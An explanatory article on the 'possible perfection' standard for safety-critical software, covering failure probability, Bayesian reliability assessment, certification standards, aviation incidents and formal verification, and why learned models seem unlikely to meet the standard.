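# The "possible perfection" requirement in safety-critical software and why machine learning models are unlikely to meet it

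## What does it mean to call software possibly perfect?

Software is "possibly perfect" if there is good reason to think that it may contain no fault that could ever cause a dangerous failure. Assessors look for this in the most critical cases when they decide, before a program goes into service, whether to trust it with a job where failure can kill people, such as shutting down a nuclear reactor, flying an airliner or controlling railway signals. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University, London, and John Rushby of SRI International, a research institute in California, developed the idea from the late 1990s on. It matters again now because engineers want to use learned models, such as neural networks, in some of the same roles. A learned model's behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, and people keep finding inputs that make such models fail.

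### Faults, failures and demands

Suppose a chemical plant has a tank whose pressure must not stay above 8 bar. A short program reads a pressure sensor ten times a second and opens a relief valve if the reading is over 8. A *demand* is an occasion on which the program must act correctly, which here means each time the pressure rises above the limit. If the valve stays shut on a demand, that is a *failure*. A *fault* is a flaw in the design or the code that can cause a failure.

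Suppose this program has a fault. It stores the pressure, in tenths of a bar, in a single byte, which can hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255. Above 25.5 bar the count starts again from 0, so the program stores 26 bar as 0.4 bar. In an ordinary pressure rise this does no harm, because the valve opens as the pressure passes 8 bar. But if the pressure jumps from 7 bar to 26 bar between readings, the program stores 0.4 bar and the valve stays shut.

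Nothing here is random. Repeat that surge a thousand times and the program fails a thousand times. People new to the field therefore often ask why engineers attach probabilities to software at all. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998), in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, answer that the uncertainty lies mostly in what will happen to the program. Nobody can say which surges the tank will undergo next year. If one demand in a million is a leap to 26 bar, and the program handles all the others, then its *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is one in a million. As a formula:

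pfd = Σ fail(x) × Op(x)

The sum runs over every possible demand x. The term fail(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise, and Op(x) is the chance that the next demand is x. Op is the *operational profile*, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) applies the same formula to neural networks and equates it with the pfd of IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems.

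A program's pfd therefore depends on where the program runs. In a plant whose pumps cannot exceed 20 bar, the valve program would have a pfd of exactly zero, even though it would still contain the flawed byte.

Littlewood and colleagues add that assessors cannot tell which untested demands would trigger a fault (if they could, they would fix it), and that they can be wrong about which demands are possible. Their example is the first launch of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and failed when it was exposed to higher accelerations than any on the older rocket.

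### The two protection systems at Sizewell B

The idea of possible perfection came out of an argument about Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two separate systems for shutting down, or "tripping", the reactor. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) describes how both systems monitor the plant for measurements outside set limits. The primary system runs on computers, while the secondary is hard-wired, meaning it uses fixed circuits and no software. Either system can trip the reactor without the other.

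Computers were new in this role, and the plan worried people. According to Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, an MP asked whether it was wise to rely solely on computers, and a minister replied that a non-computerised system would back up the primary one. Two years later, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, another minister promised that the nuclear inspectors would not consent to the primary system's software until the operator had produced an acceptable safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

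The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code and about as much configuration data. It was this large partly because it had useful extras, such as extensive testing of its own hardware, and partly because the design was meant to be reused in later plants. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults. The primary system was required to have a pfd of 10⁻³, or no more than one failure in a thousand demands. The required pfd was 10⁻⁴ for the hard-wired secondary system and 10⁻⁷ for the two together (Littlewood, 2000, *The use of proof in diversity arguments*).

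Multiplying 10⁻³ by 10⁻⁴ does give 10⁻⁷, but the multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Nobody could assume that they would, since a demand that is hard for one may well be hard for the other. As Littlewood reconstructs the reasoning, 10⁻⁴ seemed so cautious a figure for such simple circuits that the caution would make up for any dependence. He was not satisfied, because this argument uses a margin in one quantity to offset a shortfall of unknown size in a quite different one.

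His alternative was to claim that the secondary system's circuits were so simple that they might contain no design fault at all. A regulator would be right not to accept this as certain, but might accept that the chance of the circuits containing a fault was, say, one in 10,000. An assessor may then multiply that chance by the primary system's probability of failure on demand, under conditions that are easier to defend than assuming that the two systems fail independently.

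Littlewood also noticed that someone may be ready to believe that a simple system has a failure rate of zero, yet never believe a rate of one in a billion per hour. This seems paradoxical because zero is the lower rate, but the two claims need different kinds of evidence. The case for zero is based on the system's simplicity and on logical proof. Someone who claims one in a billion accepts that the system has faults, and then needs an impractical amount of evidence to show that they almost never cause a failure.

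### Perfection is not the same as correctness

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, define a perfect system as one that will not fail however much operational exposure it receives. They count only critical failures, the events that the safety case exists to rule out, and exclude hardware that breaks or wears out. They admit that the word "comes with extensive baggage" but prefer it to "correctness", because engineers judge correctness against a written specification.

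Perfection is easier to achieve than full compliance with the specification in one respect, because only dangerous faults count against it. A misspelt message on an operator's screen breaks a shutdown system's specification but endangers no one. Perfection is also much harder to achieve in another respect, because the specification itself may be wrong. If the engineers at the chemical plant had specified that the valve must open whenever *the stored value* exceeds 80, the flawed program would meet the specification. A mathematician could give a valid proof that it did, but the valve would still stay shut at 26 bar.

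Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, judges that software built to the wrong requirements is probably the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. Littlewood and Rushby discuss an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped for lack of fuel, although there was plenty in other tanks. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to be in charge. The one that the system rated healthier had a fault that kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. The root cause was a mistaken definition of "healthy" in the requirements.

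*Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) defines perfection relative to a specific operating environment. By this definition, the valve program is perfect at the plant with the weak pumps but not at the other plant. Anyone who claims perfection has to state where the software will run and be right about what can happen there.

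### Possible, plausible, likely

Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect. "Possibly" is a neutral starting point, which Littlewood and Rushby expect assessors to revise to "plausible" or even "likely" as supporting evidence comes in. This evidence could include a formal specification that captures the critical properties, a proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. Assessors then express the strength of the case as a *probability of imperfection*, written pnp for "not perfect". It is the chance that there is at least one demand on which the software would fail.

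This is an odd probability, since a given program either has such a fault or does not. One way to interpret it is to imagine all the programs that comparable teams, using comparable methods, might have written for the same job, and to let pnp be the share of them that are imperfect. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest asking certifiers a similar question: of 100 systems that have met a certain group of assurance objectives, how many might ever fail because of the flaws those objectives are meant to exclude? Someone assessing one real program has no such population to count, so for them pnp is a degree of belief.

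There is little evidence on which to base the belief. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, saw no special difficulty in gathering statistics on how often well-verified programs turn out to be faulty, but found that nobody was gathering them. Fourteen years later, Littlewood and Rushby still had little idea what values assessors would arrive at in practice. They thought figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000 were credible for suitable software, and used the most cautious of these in their worked example.

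The attraction of the number is that it covers a whole lifetime of use. If q is the pfd that the software has in the event that it is imperfect, then, for independent demands,

P(no failure in n demands) = (1 − pnp) + pnp × (1 − q)ⁿ

The first term, the probability that the software is perfect, stays constant as the number of demands grows, while the second, the probability that it is imperfect but survives anyway, shrinks. Someone who is 99% confident of perfection can therefore be at least 99% confident of no failures in a hundred demands or a billion. Without the possibility of perfection, the same confidence over more demands requires a lower probability of failure on demand (pfd). Zhao and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in surviving 100 demands requires a pfd of about 10⁻⁴, and that 10,000 demands require about 10⁻⁶.

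Bertolino and Strigini point out that even if software has a 99% chance of being perfect, an assessor doesn't know how bad it is in the remaining 1% of cases. Software claimed to be perfect therefore still needs testing. The Ariane 5 guidance system, for example, had a defect that was certain to destroy the rocket, and a single realistic test would have exposed it.

Probably few programs could justify a claim of possible perfection. The 1998 report, from a study group that Littlewood chaired, concluded that claims of complete perfection cannot be sustained "even for programs of only relatively modest complexity", and that the main hope was to isolate the critical functions from everything else. Bertolino and Strigini could imagine better than 90% confidence in perfection for a tiny, heavily checked program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or for a claim about one narrow kind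 of failure that a formal proof excludes.

No safety standard seems to demand "possible perfection" by name. Researchers use the phrase to describe what the standards in effect aim for, using methods that are mostly meant to keep faults out and seldom to measure how often software fails. Bertolino and Strigini call this attitude "perfectionist" and say that it prevails in industry, though usually unspoken. In their experience, which they admit was limited, the people who build or approve life-critical software see another round of checking as a way to raise the chance that no dangerous defect is left.

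### One failure is enough

Suppose the chemical plant also has a large control program that balances dozens of tanks and can shut down the whole site. Its makers accept that it has faults and claim a pfd below 10⁻³, while the makers of the small valve program claim perfection. The assessors run each program through 10,000 simulated demands, drawn to match the operational profile. The controller fails once, and the valve program doesn't fail.

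The controller's claim survives this easily. At a pfd of 10⁻³ the assessors would have expected about ten failures, and they saw one.

A reviewer reading the valve program then notices the single byte. The program has passed every test, and with a pfd of one in a million it is very probably the more reliable of the two. But its makers claimed that it would not fail on any demand, and that claim is false because the reviewer has identified a demand on which it would fail.

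Under Littlewood and Rushby's rule, if testing reveals a failure or analysis reveals a fault, the claim of perfection is destroyed and the developers must replace the component entirely. This applies even when the repair is as small as using two bytes instead of one. Confidence in perfection rested largely on the people and methods behind the program, which let this fault through and may have let through others. Rushby and colleagues make the same point about assurance in general. Nobody expects the final checks on critical software to find faults, so finding any casts serious doubt on the whole development process. The rule applies to the final assessment, and Littlewood and Rushby allow developers to find and fix faults at earlier stages. The makers of the valve program could also fall back on a pfd claim, as long as they then supported it with its own evidence.

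This rule looks very hard for learned models to meet. Bensalem and colleagues write that in machine learning "the failures are too easy to find", and they doubt that a perfect or even possibly perfect model exists for any real-world application. They discuss the point in only a few sentences, and it depends on whether the failures people find are critical, whether they occur on demands the system could really encounter, and whether anything could do for a neural network what simplicity and proof do for a few lines of code.

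## Why can testing alone not show that critical software is safe enough?

Makers who can't claim that their program is perfect can still claim that it seldom fails, and they can support this by running it many times and counting the failures. This works for modest targets, such as the pfd below 10⁻³ required of the chemical plant's control program. An assessor who starts with no opinion about the pfd can be 99% confident that the program meets this target after about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure, which a good simulator might run in a few days. Software that flies an airliner has a far stricter target, and no feasible amount of testing comes close to demonstrating it.

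### One failure in a billion hours

In US and European aviation rules, a *catastrophic failure condition* is one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Any such condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. Engineers usually express this as a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour of flight, or once in a billion hours. (Flight controls work all the time, so a rate per hour suits them better than a pfd.)

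The figure comes from a kind of budget. Suppose that a manufacturer sells 100 aircraft of one type, and that each flies 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ hours

For the fleet to fly those ten million hours without a catastrophe, the rate of catastrophic failure for the whole aircraft can be at most about 10⁻⁷ per hour. Many systems could bring an aircraft down, so engineers by convention assume about 100 catastrophic failure conditions and give each an equal share of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

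A target of 10⁻⁹ per hour is reasonable given how many hours a fleet flies and how many failure conditions an aircraft has. Over ten million flight hours, a condition that just meets the target has a 1% chance of occurring, so with 100 such conditions the expected number of catastrophes is one. Some aircraft types fly far more hours than that. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, in which a single critical system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe. The paper calls this requirement reasonable, since an aircraft probably has many such systems. It also mentions a processor for urban trains with a required failure rate below 10⁻¹² per hour.

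### A hundred thousand years of tests

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers would have to run the software for about a billion hours to expect one failure. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) converts this to around 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked at ways to shorten the testing time. Their example is a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. With ten copies on test, about as many as anyone can usually afford, the first failure would be expected after 114,155 years. One failure is also a very poor basis for estimating a rate, so a proper estimate would take even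 longer.

Running tests faster than real time helps if the software rarely receives inputs. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 days. But a flight-control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing at that speed would save no time. A person or program must also check each output, which often takes longer than producing it.

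Testing would still take too long even if debugging improved a program steadily enough for testers to extrapolate from the trend. To extrapolate, they fit a curve, known as a *reliability growth model*, to the failures so far and estimate how reliable the program is now. Butler and Finelli did this for a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

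Littlewood and Strigini explain that testers tend to first find the faults that cause frequent failures, so each later fix removes a rarer fault and improves the program less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and another long run without failures seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't.

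Having three teams write separate versions and letting the majority decide does not help either. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, then two given versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. But suppose joint failures actually occur once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli point out that 100 years of testing would most likely not reveal one. Showing by testing that joint failures are rare enough would therefore take too long, just as it does for failures of a single version.

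### Why a clean record gives only even odds

Testers of critical software hope to see no failures at all, so it matters how much a clean record is worth. Suppose that an assessor knows nothing about a program and treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Statisticians call this a *uniform prior*, a prior being what someone believes before seeing the evidence. If the program then handles n demands without a failure, the chance that it will handle m more is

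(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

Deriving the formula doesn't require calculus. Suppose the program's pfd is a random number between 0 and 1. Each demand also gets a random number between 0 and 1, and the program fails the demand if that number is lower than the pfd. The program passes n demands exactly when the pfd is the lowest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance of this is 1/(n + 1). By the same reasoning, the chance of passing n + m demands is 1/(n + m + 1), and dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the formula.

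If m equals n, the probability is just over one half, so a program that has passed 1,000 tests has about even odds of passing all of the next 1,000. Its chance of passing all of the next 10,000 is 1,001/11,001, or about 9%.

Littlewood and Strigini derive the same rule for software that runs continuously. If the test record is the only evidence, a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without a failure requires a billion hours of testing without one. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, estimates that about 100,000 hours of testing is feasible for aircraft software. By this rule, software that passes such a test has about one chance in 10,000 of running for a billion hours without a failure.

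Nobody who assesses flight software thinks that a pfd of 90% is as likely as any other, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that their ignorant assessor is unrealistic. They also consider an assessor with prior beliefs, who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. In one of their examples, the assessor reaches even odds after the test only if they had already put the chance at 46%. In another, they had already put it at 49.9%, so the test made almost no difference. An assessor who is very confident after a modest test must have had most of that confidence before it.

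### Starting from a belief that there are no faults

Such confidence can reasonably come from a belief that the software is perfect, which developers try to justify through careful design and checking. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults (1 − pnp in the earlier notation), and let q be its pfd if it does have faults. By the earlier formula, the probability that the software handles m demands without failure is p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ᵐ, which never falls below p.

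A high p is not enough by itself. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight or less, and the other 10% have a probability of 10⁻². A passenger who knows only that a model is new faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. Tests are good at removing this kind of risk because a model that bad would almost certainly have an accident within 1,000 flights.

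Bayes' theorem combines the belief with the tests. After n demands without a failure, the chance of surviving m more is

[p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ]

Nobody knows q. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, avoid guessing it by using *conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI), an approach that goes back to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The assessor states only p, then finds the value of q that gives the lowest answer. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that spreading belief over many values of q can't give a lower answer than the worst single value.

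Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a piece of software has no faults, and the software passes 1,000 tests. The table shows the chance, for several values of q, that it will handle 10,000 more demands without failing.

| If faulty, it fails once in | Chance that faulty software passes the 1,000 tests | Chance that it then survives 10,000 demands | Assessor's overall chance of no failure in 10,000 demands |
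|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demands | 0.004% | almost 0 | over 99.99% |
| 1,000 demands | 37% | 0.005% | 98.1% |
| 4,000 demands | 78% | 8% | 96.4% |
| 10,000 demands | 90% | 37% | 97.1% |
| 1,000,000 demands | 99.9% | 99% | 99.95% |

Software that fails once in 100 demands would almost certainly have failed at least one of the 1,000 tests, so the assessor can all but rule it out. Software that fails once in a million demands will probably get through the next 10,000 without failing. The worst case is software that fails about once in 4,100 demands, because it will probably pass the tests and then probably fail later. Even allowing for this worst case, the overall chance of no failure in the next 10,000 demands is about 96%, compared with only 9% for the assessor who started with the uniform prior and saw the same test results.

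Most of that 96% comes from the assessor's initial 95% confidence that the software is free of faults. The tests add more confidence about the near future, where the worst-case chance of no failure over the next 1,000 demands is 98.7%. A weaker initial belief also helps. If the assessor gives the software only a 50% chance of being free of faults, the worst-case chance of no failure over the next 1,000 demands is 83%, compared with even odds under the uniform prior.

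Strigini and Povyakalo warn that choosing a pessimistic-looking assumption, instead of searching for the worst case, can make an assessor overconfident. An assessor might assume that faulty software is equally likely to have any pfd from 0 to 1, so that on average it fails half the time. Software that bad hardly ever passes 1,000 tests, so once the software has passed them, this assessor would be 99.995% sure that it would handle the next 10,000 demands without failing. In the worst case, the figure is only 96%.

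An assessor who assumes less about the software before testing can need many more tests. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many failure-free tests an assessor needs for 99% confidence that the software will handle the next 46 demands without failing. Under a uniform prior, the assessor needs 4,602. An assessor who keeps only a few of the beliefs contained in that prior and assumes the worst about the rest needs between about 39,000 and 47,000.

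A single failure during the tests disproves perfection. It also reduces the worst-case chance of surviving any future demand to zero in this calculation, because the assessor has assumed nothing about how unreliable faulty software might be. According to Salako and Muhammad, an assessor can avoid this result only with strong evidence that the software is very reliable even if it is imperfect.

### Bootstrapping

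Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this to a rule of thumb. An assessor who is 95% confident that the software has no faults, and has seen it run for n hours without a failure, can expect about 10n more failure-free hours. A claim about a billion hours would still need 100 million hours of tests, but the first claim can cover a much shorter period. In the first year, the few aircraft in service might fly 100,000 hours between them, and 10,000 hours of tests are enough to cover that. If the year passes without a failure, the total reaches 110,000 hours and supports a claim about the next 1.1 million. Engineers call this *bootstrapping*, and five such steps would take the fleet past a billion hours. Rushby and colleagues illustrate the gap between testing and service with the Airbus A320 family, which had made over 62 million flights by 2014, whereas the flight tests before certification might amount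 to about a thousand.

The chance of completing all five steps stays above the original 95%. Multiplying the chances for each step, about 96% each, gives only 83%. That figure is too low because the worst q differs from step to step, while a real program has only one q.

A record of safe operation supports confidence for less time when the fleet is growing. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate that someone who is 92% confident that a system has no faults, and wants 95% confidence that it will have no mishap, can have that confidence for about five times as much operation as the system has already completed safely. In one of their examples, five self-driving vehicles work on a restricted site for two years without a mishap. These 120 vehicle-months support confidence in 600 more. Five vehicles would take ten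 years to complete those, but if the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will complete them in ten months. If the maker adds only three a month for the first year, the period covered never drops below about 15 months.

Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that this kind of scheme experiments on the public. In his 2022 talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that makers put other road users at undue risk when they use mishap-free test driving to justify more driving, and that releasing vehicles in phases has the same problem. The even-odds rule supports him, because a maker who knows only that its cars have driven 1,000 hours without a crash has about even odds of completing the next 1,000 without one.

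Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified confidence in the software. They may be reading him too generously, since his talk also criticised bootstrapping based on "probably perfect" arguments. They grant that the earliest users bear more risk than later ones, but consider this ethical as long as the risk is tolerable from the first day and then falls.

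Whether the risk is tolerable on the first day depends mostly on p, the prior probability that the software is perfect. If an assessor assumes 95% when the evidence justified only 50%, the worst-case chance of completing the first tenfold increase in mileage without a failure is about 60% instead of 96%, and the first customers bear that extra risk. Koopman proposes building up the safety case in stages, rather than building up the mileage in stages.

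### What the calculations take for granted

This arithmetic holds only if the tests resemble real use. Testers must know the operational profile accurately and pick demands from it at random. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that using the system "randomly" doesn't achieve this. If the chemical plant's simulator never produces a jump from 7 bar to 26 bar, successful tests provide no evidence about how the software would handle that jump, however many tests are run.

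The testers also need a reliable way to tell success from failure. If they judged the valve program by the flawed specification, which refers only to the stored value, they would record a success even when the valve stayed shut during a surge to 26 bar.

The formulas also treat demands as independent, like separate tosses of a coin. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give reasons to doubt this. Rough weather can stress an aircraft for many minutes, and one failure can corrupt a program's memory and make the next failure more likely. When Salako and Zhao allow for such dependence, they find cases in which a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with a few. One plausible reason is that a long run of successes might come from a single easy stretch, while scattered failures suggest that the demands were independent.

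Finally, using past results to predict future safety assumes that the software and its operating conditions stay similar. An update creates a new program, which may have faults that the old one lacked, and a move to a new site changes the operational profile. Some of the earlier evidence may still count after a move. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which driving software moves to an area where difficult situations are somewhat rarer. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the worst-case confidence that the software meets its target is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 from the old area raises it to 89.9%, but further driving there would add very little.

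## How do safety standards build confidence that software has no faults?

Assessors need most of their confidence in critical software before the tests begin. This confidence comes from how people built and checked the software, and safety standards set requirements for both. IEC 61508 is the general standard, ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles, and DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft.

All three standards grade software. DO-178C has five levels based on the severity of a failure, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. ISO 26262 bases its grades on severity, how often the dangerous situation arises, and whether the driver could still avoid harm. IEC 61508 has four "safety integrity levels", which depend on how much the system must reduce a risk.

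A higher grade means more work. Rushby and colleagues count 71 objectives for Level A under DO-178C, 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. One of the two objectives that Level A adds to Level B concerns testing. Suppose the valve program opens the valve if the pressure is over 8 bar *and* a maintenance switch is off. At Level B, the tests must include cases where the program decides to open the valve and cases where it decides not to. At Level A, they must also show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome on its own. IEC 61508 relies more on tables of techniques, which it marks as "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level.

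None of this requires measuring how often the software fails. IEC 61508 does set a target failure rate for each level. At the highest level, a safety function that runs continuously must have a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Engineers use failure data to support that number for the hardware, but for the software they apply the techniques listed for the level. (An annex describes statistical testing of existing software, but only as guidance.) DO-178B, the 1992 predecessor of DO-178C, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Bertolino and Strigini argue that using a level's techniques does not justify claiming that a program has reached that level's failure rate.

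### From the hazard to the running program

Engineers start from what could hurt people and derive what the system must do, then what the software must do, then a design, and finally the code. At each step, someone checks the result against the step before it.

| Link | What people check | How the valve program could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard to system requirement | Would a system that met this requirement prevent the accident? | The tank can burst at 7 bar, so a limit of 8 bar is too high |
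| System requirement to software requirement | Does the software requirement cover all that the system needs from the software? | The requirement refers to the stored value, not the pressure |
| Software requirement to design | Would this design meet the requirement for every input? | The designer allows one byte for a reading that can exceed 25.5 bar |
| Design to source code | Does the code do what the design describes, and nothing else? | The programmer types "less than" for "greater than" |
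| Source code to running program | Does the compiled program pass tests of every requirement? | The compiler turns correct code into wrong machine instructions |

DO-178C covers the last four links and leaves the first to separate guidance on aircraft systems. If the software requirement is right, the developers have two good chances to catch the single-byte fault. A reviewer may ask what range of pressures the byte must hold, and the tests must include abnormal inputs, such as 26 bar. But if the requirement refers to the stored value, every later check compares the program with a faulty requirement.

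Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote talk on software assurance, says that the step from a requirement about the world to a specification for the machine is particularly hard. People are bad at writing down everything they need, and whoever checks this step has to understand both the world and the machine. Shaw adds that developers check data less often than code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had validated the code in February, and the July update changed only the data. DO-178C has objectives for such files, but they involve checking the data against its requirements, so they too depend on the requirements being right.

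### More confidence in the same claim

The link between meeting 71 objectives and failing less than once in a billion hours isn't obvious. Level A software may fail less often than Level B software because it has fewer faults. Rushby and colleagues find this explanation intuitive but hard to work with, because the number of faults is a poor guide to the failure rate. A program with one fault may fail every day, while a program with 50 may run for centuries without failing.

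They propose instead that meeting extra objectives raises an assessor's confidence in a single claim, that the software has no critical faults. For illustration, an assessor might be 90% confident of this for one program and 99% confident for another that has met more objectives. The assessor then doesn't need to estimate the failure rate separately, because software without faults doesn't fail.

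Bertolino and Strigini argued in 1998 that standards which prescribe ways to avoid defects make sense if developers who follow them have a good chance of delivering a product with none. Otherwise, standards writers should worry much more about how often the remaining defects will cause failures. Bertolino and Strigini consider a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. A critical system that fails once in ten million flights has only about a 70% chance of completing them all without a failure. For a car model that makes three billion trips, even a rate of one failure in a billion trips leaves only a 5% chance of no failures, whereas confidence that the software has no faults does not shrink with use.

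This argument shows that the standards would be sensible if they worked, but not whether they do. Bertolino and Strigini themselves suggest that certification may be useful mainly because it challenges developers to improve their products, and may not be a sound basis for deciding which products are safe enough.

### The record in the air

If the standards often yield software without critical faults, most Level A software should run for its whole life without a critical failure. The best-known record is consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues report that the Airbus A320 family had made about 80 million flights by 2013, and that Airbus flight-control systems had apparently had no critical failure. At a little under two hours per flight, 80 million flights is roughly 150 million hours.

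Even this much experience can't show whether software is perfect or just fails very rarely. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the usual limit, would still have about a 22% chance of flying 150 million hours without a failure. The system's design may also partly explain the record. Airbus uses differently designed computers side by side, so one may have compensated for a failure in another. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018) note in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* that the record isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

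In October 2008 a Qantas A330, another Airbus type, twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its sensor units had sent bursts of false readings for the angle at which the wings met the air. The flight-control computers could filter out a single false spike, but not two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau reported in 2011 that it knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister type, the A340. A realistic test programme would probably not have produced that pattern by chance.

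In the Boeing 737 MAX, the error was at the top of the chain. A function called MCAS lowered the nose if a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, and it relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019 the sensor in use gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes. The software met its requirements. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board in 2019, Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem.

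Neither better coding nor more tests against the same requirements would have prevented either crash. The mistake also affected the grading, since the engineers who choose the grade rely on the same hazard analysis as those who write the requirements. By Littlewood and Rushby's definition, MCAS was imperfect from the start, even though it met its requirements. The objectives of DO-178C mostly raise confidence that software does what its requirements describe. To be confident that the software is perfect, an assessor must also be confident in the requirements, and both the A330 and the 737 MAX give reasons to be cautious about them.

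### What proofs leave out

A mathematical proof is the most rigorous check on the lower links of the chain. seL4 is a kernel, the innermost part of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code. Its developers proved that, for every input, the code does exactly what its specification describes, and a computer checked the proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells such verification, stress in *The proof is in the spec* that experts first spent years on the specification. The original 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, some low-level code and the hardware were correct.

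CompCert is a compiler, a program that turns source code into machine instructions, and it comes with a proof that its output behaves as the source code specifies. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the project behind Dafny, a language for verified programs, reports that the proofs take eight times as many lines as the compiler. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) compared eleven compilers on randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs. The few in CompCert were in parts outside the proof or came from an incomplete description of the processor. After its developers fixed these, CompCert produced no wrong programs in six processor-years of testing, while every other compiler in the study produced some.

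*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports similar results for programs that run across several computers. It found 16 bugs in three verified systems, and some of these bugs crashed servers or gave users wrong results. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on false assumptions about things like the network or the files on disk. A few were in the specifications and the verification tools.

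These studies are probably the best evidence that conventional software can come close to perfection. The proofs nearly eliminated faults in what they covered, and the remaining faults were in the assumptions and the specification. The proofs were very expensive, so until recently few programs had one.

AI has reduced the work that formal verification requires. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by "fuzzing", which means running them on many automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Claude turned these tests into theorems that cover every input up to a fixed size, rather than only the inputs that fuzzing happened to generate.

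EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 tests and all inputs under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to the compiled machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they assume that a mathematical model of the processor and the Linux operating system is accurate. They run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. During this work, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

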